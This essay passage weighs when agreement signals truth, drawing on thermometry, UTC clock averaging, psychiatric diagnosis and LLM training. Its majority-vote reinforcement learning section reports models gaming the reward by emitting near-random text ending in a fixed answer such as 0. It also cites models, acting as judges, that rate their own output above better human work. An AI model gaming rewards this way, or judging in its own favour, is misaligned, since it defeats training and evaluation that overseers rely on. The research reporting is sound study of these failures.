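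By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a straight rising line, though 20 of those had started with something else. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one had not settled after nine students.

The chains started from different data and had no contact with each other, but they agreed because the students all expected wider bars to go with taller ones. Separating the parties therefore doesn't guarantee that their agreement is informative, because they may already share an error.

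### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers often improve a language model's answers by sampling several attempts at a question and taking the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard justification. If each attempt is independently correct with probability $p$, the chance that most of $N$ attempts are correct, for odd $N$, is

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k},$$

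which approaches 1 as $N$ grows if $p$ is above one half. With $p = 0.58$, for example, a majority of 101 attempts is right about 95 per cent of the time.

Attempts by one model are not independent in the way majority voting requires. Suppose 60 per cent of questions are easy, and the model answers these correctly in 90 per cent of its attempts. On the rest, it is right in 10 per cent of its attempts and usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 58 per cent, and a majority vote over 101 attempts is right on only about 60 per cent of questions. More attempts don't help, because they repeat the same mistakes. *DE-Venus* (2026), which describes a framework for training on few labels, warns that voting can reinforce a consistent error.

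Some researchers nevertheless use the majority answer as a training signal. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without giving it the answers. For each question, the method samples 64 attempts, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards attempts that match it, which makes similar outputs more likely.

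Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on the easier MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. Training on one test also improved the model's scores on others, so it had done more than settle on answers to particular questions.

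The method works best where the model is already capable. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that 30 steps of this training raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 16.3 points, but its score on SynLogic, a set of logic problems, by only 3 points, to 5.2 per cent.

Results from longer training are less encouraging. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen mathematics model by majority vote and tested it on separate problems. Its accuracy peaked at about double the starting level, which on two of the three training sets matched training with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 per cent of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed.

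As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always match the majority. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Every attempt at two unrelated problems, one about a sugar solution and the other about a spinning wheel, ended with the answer 0 and earned full reward. The model gave 0 even though its working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the maximum speed.

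Regnault could have redrawn the scales of his mercury thermometers until they matched at 350 degrees. They would then have passed his test without becoming more accurate. Agreement between a model's attempts can be informative before training, because nothing has yet rewarded the model for agreeing with itself. Once training rewards agreement directly, agreement is a much weaker sign that the answers are right.

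### Why the gains come first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what the majority reward does to a single question. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and training fully optimises the reward in each round, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its previous state. The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by the same factor every round. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40 per cent passes 95 per cent after five rounds. A correct answer that started at 30 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent.

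Actual training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues proved that it still converges to probability 1 on the model's initial majority answer. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises every round. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with a majority. The model's main answer changed between correct and incorrect on only three problems. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured.

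The large gains in *TTRL* are still possible because training on one question also affects others. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems where the most rewarded attempt was usually wrong, yet it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. More confidence helps wherever the model already leans towards the right answer. In *TTRL*, majority answers also improved during training, so later rewards were based on better labels.

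Effects that spread between questions can also do harm. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to changes that push all answers the same way, such as a bias towards one value. A shared bias gains reward from every problem at once, while a change that helps with a single problem gains reward only from that problem, so larger training sets make collapse more likely. Removing the shared bias prevented collapse, and restoring it made the models collapse again. Models that were confident from the start never collapsed, though a confident model can be consistently wrong.

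*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers used as labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Leaving out the wrong majority answers stabilised training, but identifying them required knowing the correct answers. He et al. tried many training settings and five rewards based on the model's own outputs. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, although small training sets were safer.

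Researchers still disagree about when training on majority votes works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority rewards can sometimes replace verification, but notes that apparent gains can also come from test questions in the original training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, in a single run, learned to solve some problems its majority answer had initially gotten wrong but got worse at others, probably because training kept rewarding a wrong majority answer.

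### Models that learn from each other

Using several models might be safer than using one, since they may know different things. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) tested this with pairs of language models. One model in each pair had a private set of science questions, the other had a private set of school mathematics problems, and both used the same collection of books. In each later round, both models trained on a mix of this original data and text the pair had generated.

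The table shows results for two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, before and after 15 rounds. The first four rows give the loss on real questions, where lower is better. The last two show how similar the models' outputs were, with 1 as the maximum.

| Measure | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
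| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
| Similarity on mathematics | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

When half the data was generated, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and lost little in its own. The improvement came from real questions that only one model had seen, which reached the other through generated text. When all the data was generated, the mathematics model became much worse at mathematics.

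The similarity scores rose by almost the same amount in both cases, so we need the losses on real questions to tell whether two models agree because each has learned something true from the other or because both have lost detail. Vu and colleagues warn that if models become more alike in this way, a bias in one could spread to many.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, studied larger groups. They drew each group as a network, with an arrow from each model to the models that train on its output. A stable source is anything in the network that stays the same from round to round, such as a supply of real data or a model that nobody retrains. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, a model collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from models that no stable source reaches. Collapse here means that the model's error grows without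 limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

The averaging example shows how such a group can drift while its members go on agreeing. Suppose three models each start with 100 real numbers. In every later round, each trains on 100 generated numbers, half from each of the other two. With a standard deviation of 1, the typical figures are:

| Rounds | Difference between two models | Error of the three models' average |
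|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 5.8 |

The models stay close because each one averages the others, but nothing stops their common value from drifting. Anyone who monitored only the differences between models would see no change between round 100 and round 10,000, although the error had grown tenfold.

Real data don't fully protect a model that also learns from this group. If a fourth model takes 90 per cent of its numbers from the real source and 10 per cent from one of the three, it inherits a tenth of that model's error. After 10,000 rounds its typical error is about 0.59 and still growing, compared with 0.10 if all its data were real. After ten rounds the inherited part would be only about 0.02, so the theorem matters mainly in the very long run.

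This is nearly a counterexample to the conjecture that outside input determines where a process settles, because the fourth model takes in plenty of good data every round and still collapses. But it sends nothing back to the other three models, so their output is also outside input, and it gets worse without limit. The conjecture therefore has to be about the quality of all the outside input, not just whether some of it is real data.

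Adding a single link between models can make all of them collapse. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, four models learn directly or indirectly from a fifth that never changes, and none of them collapses. If the fifth model starts training on the output of one of the four, all five collapse, even though another of the four still receives real data. The fixed model didn't have to be accurate to prevent collapse. Like a biased verifier, it can stop the others from drifting while passing on its own errors.

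### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, and each question has ten possible answers. The more errors they share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct. In the middle row below, half of each model's errors occur on questions where both give the same wrong answer, and their other errors are independent.

| Errors in common | How often the models agree | How often they are right when they agree |
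|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 99.9% |
| Half | 90% | 94% |
| All | 100% | 90% |

The pair of models that agrees most often provides the least evidence that an answer is correct. In the last row, the second model can never disagree with the first, so asking it adds no evidence. Agreement is good evidence only when the models could have disagreed and are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Regnault's comparison met the first requirement because some of his thermometers disagreed. It partly met the second, because varying the density and kind of gas would probably have exposed an error caused by either, but not an error common to all gases.

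A collapsing loop removes both safeguards. Models that repeatedly learn from each other's outputs can converge on the same answers even when those answers are wrong. Majority-vote training can also raise agreement simply because the model stops producing alternative answers.

Shared preferences are a problem even without repeated training. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model overrates a certain kind of argument, it may produce such arguments and then approve them as the judge, so its approval is weak evidence of quality. A judge from another developer may help, but models from different developers often learn from overlapping text, and increasingly from each other's output.

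A developer can estimate which row of the table applies by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. The developer can't work this out from the models' answers to open questions.

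## Does agreement need an anchor? Coherentist and realist answers

Developers can test their models on questions with known answers, but the first thermometer makers had no known answers to check against, and philosophers disagree about what their success proves. Chang holds that thermometry improved even though no one could say it came closer to the truth. Isaac, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, replies that measurements this precise and consistent must reflect stable features of the world.

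### Progress without a foundation

A foundationalist thinks that knowledge rests on some beliefs that need no support from others. For temperature, bodily sensations are the obvious candidates, but people have overruled them. Isaac gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter but feel warmer in winter. The thermoscope used to correct this impression can't be the foundation either, because people had accepted it for mostly matching what they felt.

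A coherentist thinks instead that beliefs support each other by fitting together. The standard objection is that the claims in a good novel also fit together without being true. Chang avoids this objection by using coherence to judge progress instead of to justify beliefs. In what Chang calls progressive coherentism, inquirers start from the system they have, suspecting that it is imperfect, and ask whether the next version is better. Chang compares this to wearing scratched glasses and looking at them in a mirror. The scratches make the view worse, but the wearer couldn't see them without the glasses.

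"Better" means a gain in any quality generally recognised as an epistemic virtue. NYU lists several philosophers' proposals. Thomas Kuhn named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and others add testability and explanatory power.

Chang leaves truth out of his working criteria because nobody could check a thermometer against the real temperature. Truth may still be the ultimate aim of science, but nobody can use it to choose between two thermometers. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes the same point about the assumption that a liquid rises evenly with temperature. He writes that before anyone has built a thermometer, "there is no thermometer to settle that question".

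This is still circular, but Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, follows van Fraassen in arguing that the circle is not vicious. It seems vicious only to someone who insists on starting without assumptions. Present-day physics can explain in retrospect why some thermometers worked better than others, and the investigators themselves could see at each stage that their instruments and theories fitted together better than before.

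Chang's view also differs from the claim that temperature scales are mere conventions. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. Tal objects that people chose air because detailed experiments showed which thermometers gave reproducible results, rather than for convenience.

### What precise agreement requires

Isaac accepts that measurement develops in loops and that nobody has independent access to the true values. His argument starts from two features of successful measurement, convergence and precision.

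Measurements converge when methods with different theoretical assumptions give the same value. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin worked it out from the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge $e$ of one electron using drops of oil, and divided it into the known charge $F$ of a mole of electrons:

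$$N_A = \frac{F}{e} \approx \frac{96{,}485}{1.602 \times 10^{-19}} \approx 6.02 \times 10^{23}.$$

The jiggling that gave Perrin his evidence was only a source of noise for Millikan. Other physicists got similar values from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky.

All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't count their agreement as independent support for that assumption. But none of them assumes the number, which distinguishes them from a chain of learners who converge because they share a prior.

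Precision means getting the same result from repeated measurements. Coherentists treat it as an internal standard because people can judge it without knowing the true value. Isaac replies that people can't make measurements precise just by deciding to. Astronomers can redefine "planet" to exclude Pluto, but experimenters can't redraw the number line to bring 99 and 101 closer together. They can choose the vessels in which boiling water gives the steadiest readings, but not how steady those readings are.

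Early measurements of Avogadro's constant and the electron's charge typically gave two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 1911, Millikan had four-figure values for both. By 2014, physicists knew Avogadro's constant to at least nine figures and the electron's charge to at least eleven.

Isaac calls the resulting view fixed point realism. A fixed point here is a stable feature of the world, such as the boiling point of water, not a state that a process leaves unchanged. Isaac claims that successful measurement correctly represents the pattern of distances between these points, even if scientists later abandon their theory of what the points are. Physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat, for instance, but kept the boiling point of water as a fixed point.

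The argument works better for the existence of stable points than for the distances between them. If all air thermometers shared the same nonlinear error, they could agree to any number of decimal places and still read 48.8 in a bath that was really at 50. Isaac can answer that a method with different assumptions would reveal the error, as the porous-plug experiment could. But Thomson's scales of 1848 and 1854 both came from the theory of ideal engines, and they space the same temperatures differently. No experiment could show that either scale is wrong, because the distances are a fact about the world only after people have chosen a definition.

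### Time as an average of clocks

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time around the world, is a harder case for a realist. It is an average of clocks that gives the most weight to those that best fit the average.

Panfilo, in *UTC and UTCr algorithms*, describes how the International Bureau of Weights and Measures produced it in 2025 from about 420 atomic clocks in 85 laboratories. Each month the bureau compares the clocks' readings and calculates

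$$\text{average}(t) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl[h_i(t) + h_i'(t)\bigr],$$

where $h_i$ is the reading of clock $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The correction $h_i'$ comes from a prediction of how the clock will run, and it keeps the average from jumping when a clock joins or leaves.

A clock's weight depends on how predictably it has run relative to the average over the past 12 months, not on whether its rate is correct. A clock that gains exactly a microsecond every day is perfectly predictable. No clock may have more than $6/N$ of the total weight, where $N$ is the number of clocks. With 420 clocks the limit is 1.4 per cent, so at least 70 clocks share the weight.

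Without a limit on weights, a clock could gain weight by agreeing with an average that it largely determines. A clock with half the weight pulls the average halfway towards its own errors, which then look half their real size. A clock with all the weight would match the average perfectly and keep all the weight, however badly it ran, which makes that state a mathematical fixed point. The limit prevents this, and a clock's errors now look at most 1.4 per cent smaller than they are.

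The average is extremely steady, but its second differs slightly from the official one. According to BIPM's *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time*, the bureau makes no attempt at this stage to match the official second. Panfilo's charts for 2014 to 2024 show the average running fast by about 6.5 parts in $10^{13}$, or 20 microseconds a year. Its rate is stable to about 1.5 parts in $10^{16}$ over a month or so, which makes the error more than 4,000 times as large as the instability.

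This difference arose in early atomic timekeeping. According to Lick Observatory's *Early atomic time scales*, it became clear during the 1970s that international atomic time had always run fast because of how the bureau then responsible for it combined the clocks. On 1 January 1977, the bureau slowed the official scale by one part in $10^{12}$ and kept the old average going under another name.

Agreement between clocks can also hide a change they share. Hydrogen masers, a type of atomic clock, now have about 94 per cent of the weight in the average. They are very steady over short periods, but their rates slowly change. If they all sped up together, the differences between them would stay the same. The average did drift against independent standards, and Arias and Panfilo estimated in *Impact of new frequency standards on the international time scales* that about a fifth of the drift could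 come from predicting each maser's behaviour as if its rate were constant. BIPM adopted a better prediction model in 2011. The average alone isn't stable enough for estimating the masers' drift, so BIPM uses a time scale that includes outside standards.

Those standards also set the official rate. The international definition of a second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can observe an atom in that state, so physicists use models to correct for heat and other effects. The bureau measures the rate's error against about 26 laboratory standards, most of which use caesium. If the error reaches one part in $10^{15}$, or a second in about 32 million years, the bureau adjusts the rate by a fifth of that amount two months later. Occasional leap seconds are then applied to the corrected scale to produce UTC.

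Tal used this system as a case study. *Caesium Seconds* (2020) quotes his conclusion that UTC is "an abstract artefact in its own right", not an estimate of a quantity that exists independently of people. Metrologists, the scientists who maintain measurement standards, try to keep UTC stable by deciding which clocks to use and how to model them, then revising those decisions when the clocks disagree. Tal thinks this process gives real knowledge of how instruments behave, but that nobody can separate the human and natural contributions to UTC's stability.

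Isaac replies that the clocks have to run steadily enough for precise comparison, and that caesium ties the average to a natural regularity. He concedes that UTC may not be a measurement at all, since people define the length of the second rather than discover it.

Tal is right that people chose caesium and the number 9,192,631,770. But they did not decide that separately built caesium standards would agree to about 15 digits. The definition also did not guarantee that other atoms would keep a steady rate relative to caesium, and about a fifth of the evaluations since 2018 came from standards using rubidium, strontium or ytterbium. Metrologists set those atoms' official frequencies by comparing standards, which built in some agreement at the start but did not ensure that it would last. UTC therefore supports Isaac on the regularity and Tal on the scale. The 1977 correction fits both accounts,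 because the clocks' agreement had kept the time scale steady without giving it the right rate.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have had more trouble finding anything comparable to caesium. Kendler claimed that steady improvement leads to the right diagnoses from any starting point, but he assumed in a footnote that present diagnoses are broadly correct. He said that if they are radically wrong, iteration will not fix them and psychiatry will need a revolution. His claim therefore applies only to starting points that are already broadly correct.

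Kendler also expected no net progress if rival schools of psychiatry took turns rewriting the manual to suit their own theories. Suppose the manual is represented by a number between 0 and 1. One school's ideal is 0, the other's is 1, and each moves the manual halfway to its ideal when it is in charge. Wherever the manual starts, it ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. Each revision halves the distance to the ideal of the school that makes it, so every revision is an improvement by that school's standard.

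Kendler thinks it is realistic to hope for "wobbly iterations", in which opinion about what matters shifts only modestly between revisions. In the example, the final swing is always a third of the distance between the two ideals, so schools that nearly agree cause only a small wobble. But a small wobble doesn't show that their shared ideal is right.

Psychiatrists can check whether they agree on a diagnosis more easily than whether it is valid, meaning that it picks out a real condition. Kendler's history of schizophrenia shows how checking for agreement can shape a diagnosis. The German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider had listed certain symptoms as typical, including voices that comment on what a person is doing. In the 1970s, Robert Spitzer and two American colleagues were writing research criteria and worried that "hallucinations" and "delusions" were too vague. They adopted Schneider's symptoms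 because evidence suggested that clinicians could assess them reliably. The symptoms then passed into the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook.

The association tested agreement directly in field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, and Darrel Regier and colleagues published the results in 2013. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately. The researchers then calculated kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

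$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the clinicians agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column applies the results to a simple case in which each clinician gives the diagnosis to 30 per cent of patients.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | First clinician's diagnoses that the second confirms |
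|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mostly dementia) | 0.78 | 85% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 77% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 62% |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 50% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 44% |
| Pure chance | 0 | 30% |

Two clinicians using the same manual often disagreed about major depression, even though it is among the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Some of the disagreement may come from patients describing themselves differently on different days.

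High agreement wouldn't have shown that the diagnoses were valid. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Although no such disease existed, two doctors could have agreed almost perfectly on whom to diagnose with it, because it is easy to establish whether someone has run away.

Kendler takes a more cautious position in *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology* (2014), which lists drapetomania among abandoned diagnoses. So many past diagnoses have turned out to be false that he thinks psychiatrists can't credibly claim to have found the final ones. He is confident that mental illness as a whole is real, but much less confident about how manuals divide it up. He cites the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, who in 1912 compared psychiatrists classifying illnesses to people who pour a liquid from one set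 of bottles into another and think each time that they are dividing it better.

Kendler therefore turns to a coherence theory, in which a diagnosis is real to the extent that it fits with other well-supported findings. These findings, which psychiatrists call validators, include genetic risk, the course of the illness and response to treatment. A revision improves a diagnosis if it ties it to more validators, or ties it to them more strongly. Passing this test is much harder than getting clinicians to agree, and drapetomania would fail it.

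The validators may support different groupings of patients, though. Patients who share genetic risks may not respond to the same treatment, and Kendler accepts that psychiatrists may have to decide which kind of coherence they value most. Regnault had no such problem, because a bath has only one temperature at a time. Two ways of grouping patients can both be useful, and the same patient can have both depression and an anxiety disorder.

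Isaac's argument is little help here because it depends on distances along a number line, and he explicitly excludes procedures that only sort things into categories. Questionnaires that produce a score don't automatically solve the problem, since a ten-point difference may mean different things at different places on the scale. Tal doubts that iteration can settle what well-being questionnaires should measure, partly because the answer depends on ethical judgements as well as stability.

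### What a closed loop leaves out

Model collapse seems to refute coherentism. Once the parish register contains only Smiths, the model predicts Smith every time, and its predictions match the data perfectly. Repeated samples give the same result, and no theory of surnames could be simpler. Simplicity is on all four lists of virtues in NYU's notes. Judged by consistency, precision and simplicity alone, the loop has made great progress.

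A coherentist has a good answer, which is that the loop achieved this harmony by discarding everything that conflicted with it. The discarded first register listed other surnames, and people with those surnames still live in the parish, so "Everyone is called Smith" doesn't cohere with either. The model has also lost scope, going from many surnames to one. Chang's method starts from respect for existing knowledge, which a clerk who deletes each old register doesn't show.

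Keeping the old registers would satisfy Chang's principle of respect but preserve any error in the first register. A coherentist must therefore also require new observations. Chang's and Kendler's accounts both include them, so model collapse counts only against a version of coherentism that lets a system determine what it must cohere with.

The philosophical accounts leave open how much observation is enough. In the averaging example, 1 per cent real data was enough to stop the error from growing without limit, but 10 per cent cut the error to about a third of its level at 1 per cent. Requiring only that observations be part of the system doesn't distinguish between these cases.

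Requiring observations does concede the need for an anchor, as a foundationalist might say, if an anchor is something that the system can't set for itself. Regnault couldn't decide how glass would expand, and the bureau can't decide how a caesium atom will behave. But such an anchor doesn't have to be beyond doubt, as a foundationalist's would. We can use a thermoscope to correct a sensation of cold, and physicists correct the readings of their caesium standards.

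Chang and Isaac would still describe some cases differently. Suppose every laboratory used ice from the same salty spring to set the zero on its thermometers. The thermometers would agree closely and fit everything the laboratories knew. A realist would say that their zero was not the melting point of pure ice, whether or not anyone found out. A coherentist would say that nobody had grounds to reject it until a new observation conflicted with it. Both would advise the experimenters to get ice from another source.

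### One value or a whole distribution

An experimenter who reads the temperature of a bath many times wants one value, so the spread in the readings is error. A generative model, however, has to reproduce a distribution, so much of the spread in its training data is what it is supposed to learn.

The same arithmetic can therefore be a success in one case and a failure in the other. Suppose we have a large set of numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 10, and we repeatedly replace every number with the average of two drawn at random from the set. In each round, the mean stays at about 170 and the variance halves.

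| Round | Standard deviation | Numbers above 190, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2,275 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 234 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the numbers are unbiased readings of an oil bath at 170 °C, each round removes error, and by round 10 nearly every number is correct to within a degree. If they are adults' heights in centimetres, almost no tall heights remain by round 2, and by round 10 all the heights are the same. In both cases, the mean stays as accurate as it was at the start.

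UTC is like the thermometer in this respect, because the disagreements between its 420 clocks are worth preserving only as evidence about which clocks to trust.

The right way to combine distributions is to pool them rather than average their outputs. If one model produces numbers close to 0 and another produces numbers close to 10, averaging their outputs in pairs gives numbers close to 5, which neither model would produce. Pooling them, by drawing half the numbers from each model, keeps both groups. Majority voting similarly loses good answers when a question has several, because it keeps only the most common one.

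The contrast is only partial, since a distribution is itself a list of values. The share of each surname in a parish can be measured, much like a temperature. But there are many such shares, and those of rare surnames are hard to measure. In a sample of 1,000 people, the typical error in a surname's estimated share is about 9 per cent of the true value if a tenth of the parish has that surname, and about 100 per cent if one person in a thousand does.

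Errors in rare items are also harder to reverse. A thermometer may read slightly low one day and slightly high the next, so its errors partly cancel. But a surname that has vanished from a parish register can't return unless someone brings it in from outside.

Psychiatry has to deal with both kinds of problem. Clinicians want to give the same patient the same diagnosis. But patients with the same disorder differ, and a committee that chose criteria only to raise agreement could keep the symptoms that are easy to recognise and leave out unusual cases. According to Tal, the philosopher Leah McClimans argues that uniformity is not always the right goal for quality-of-life questionnaires either, because open-ended questions can bring out relevant information that patients would otherwise have no chance to give.
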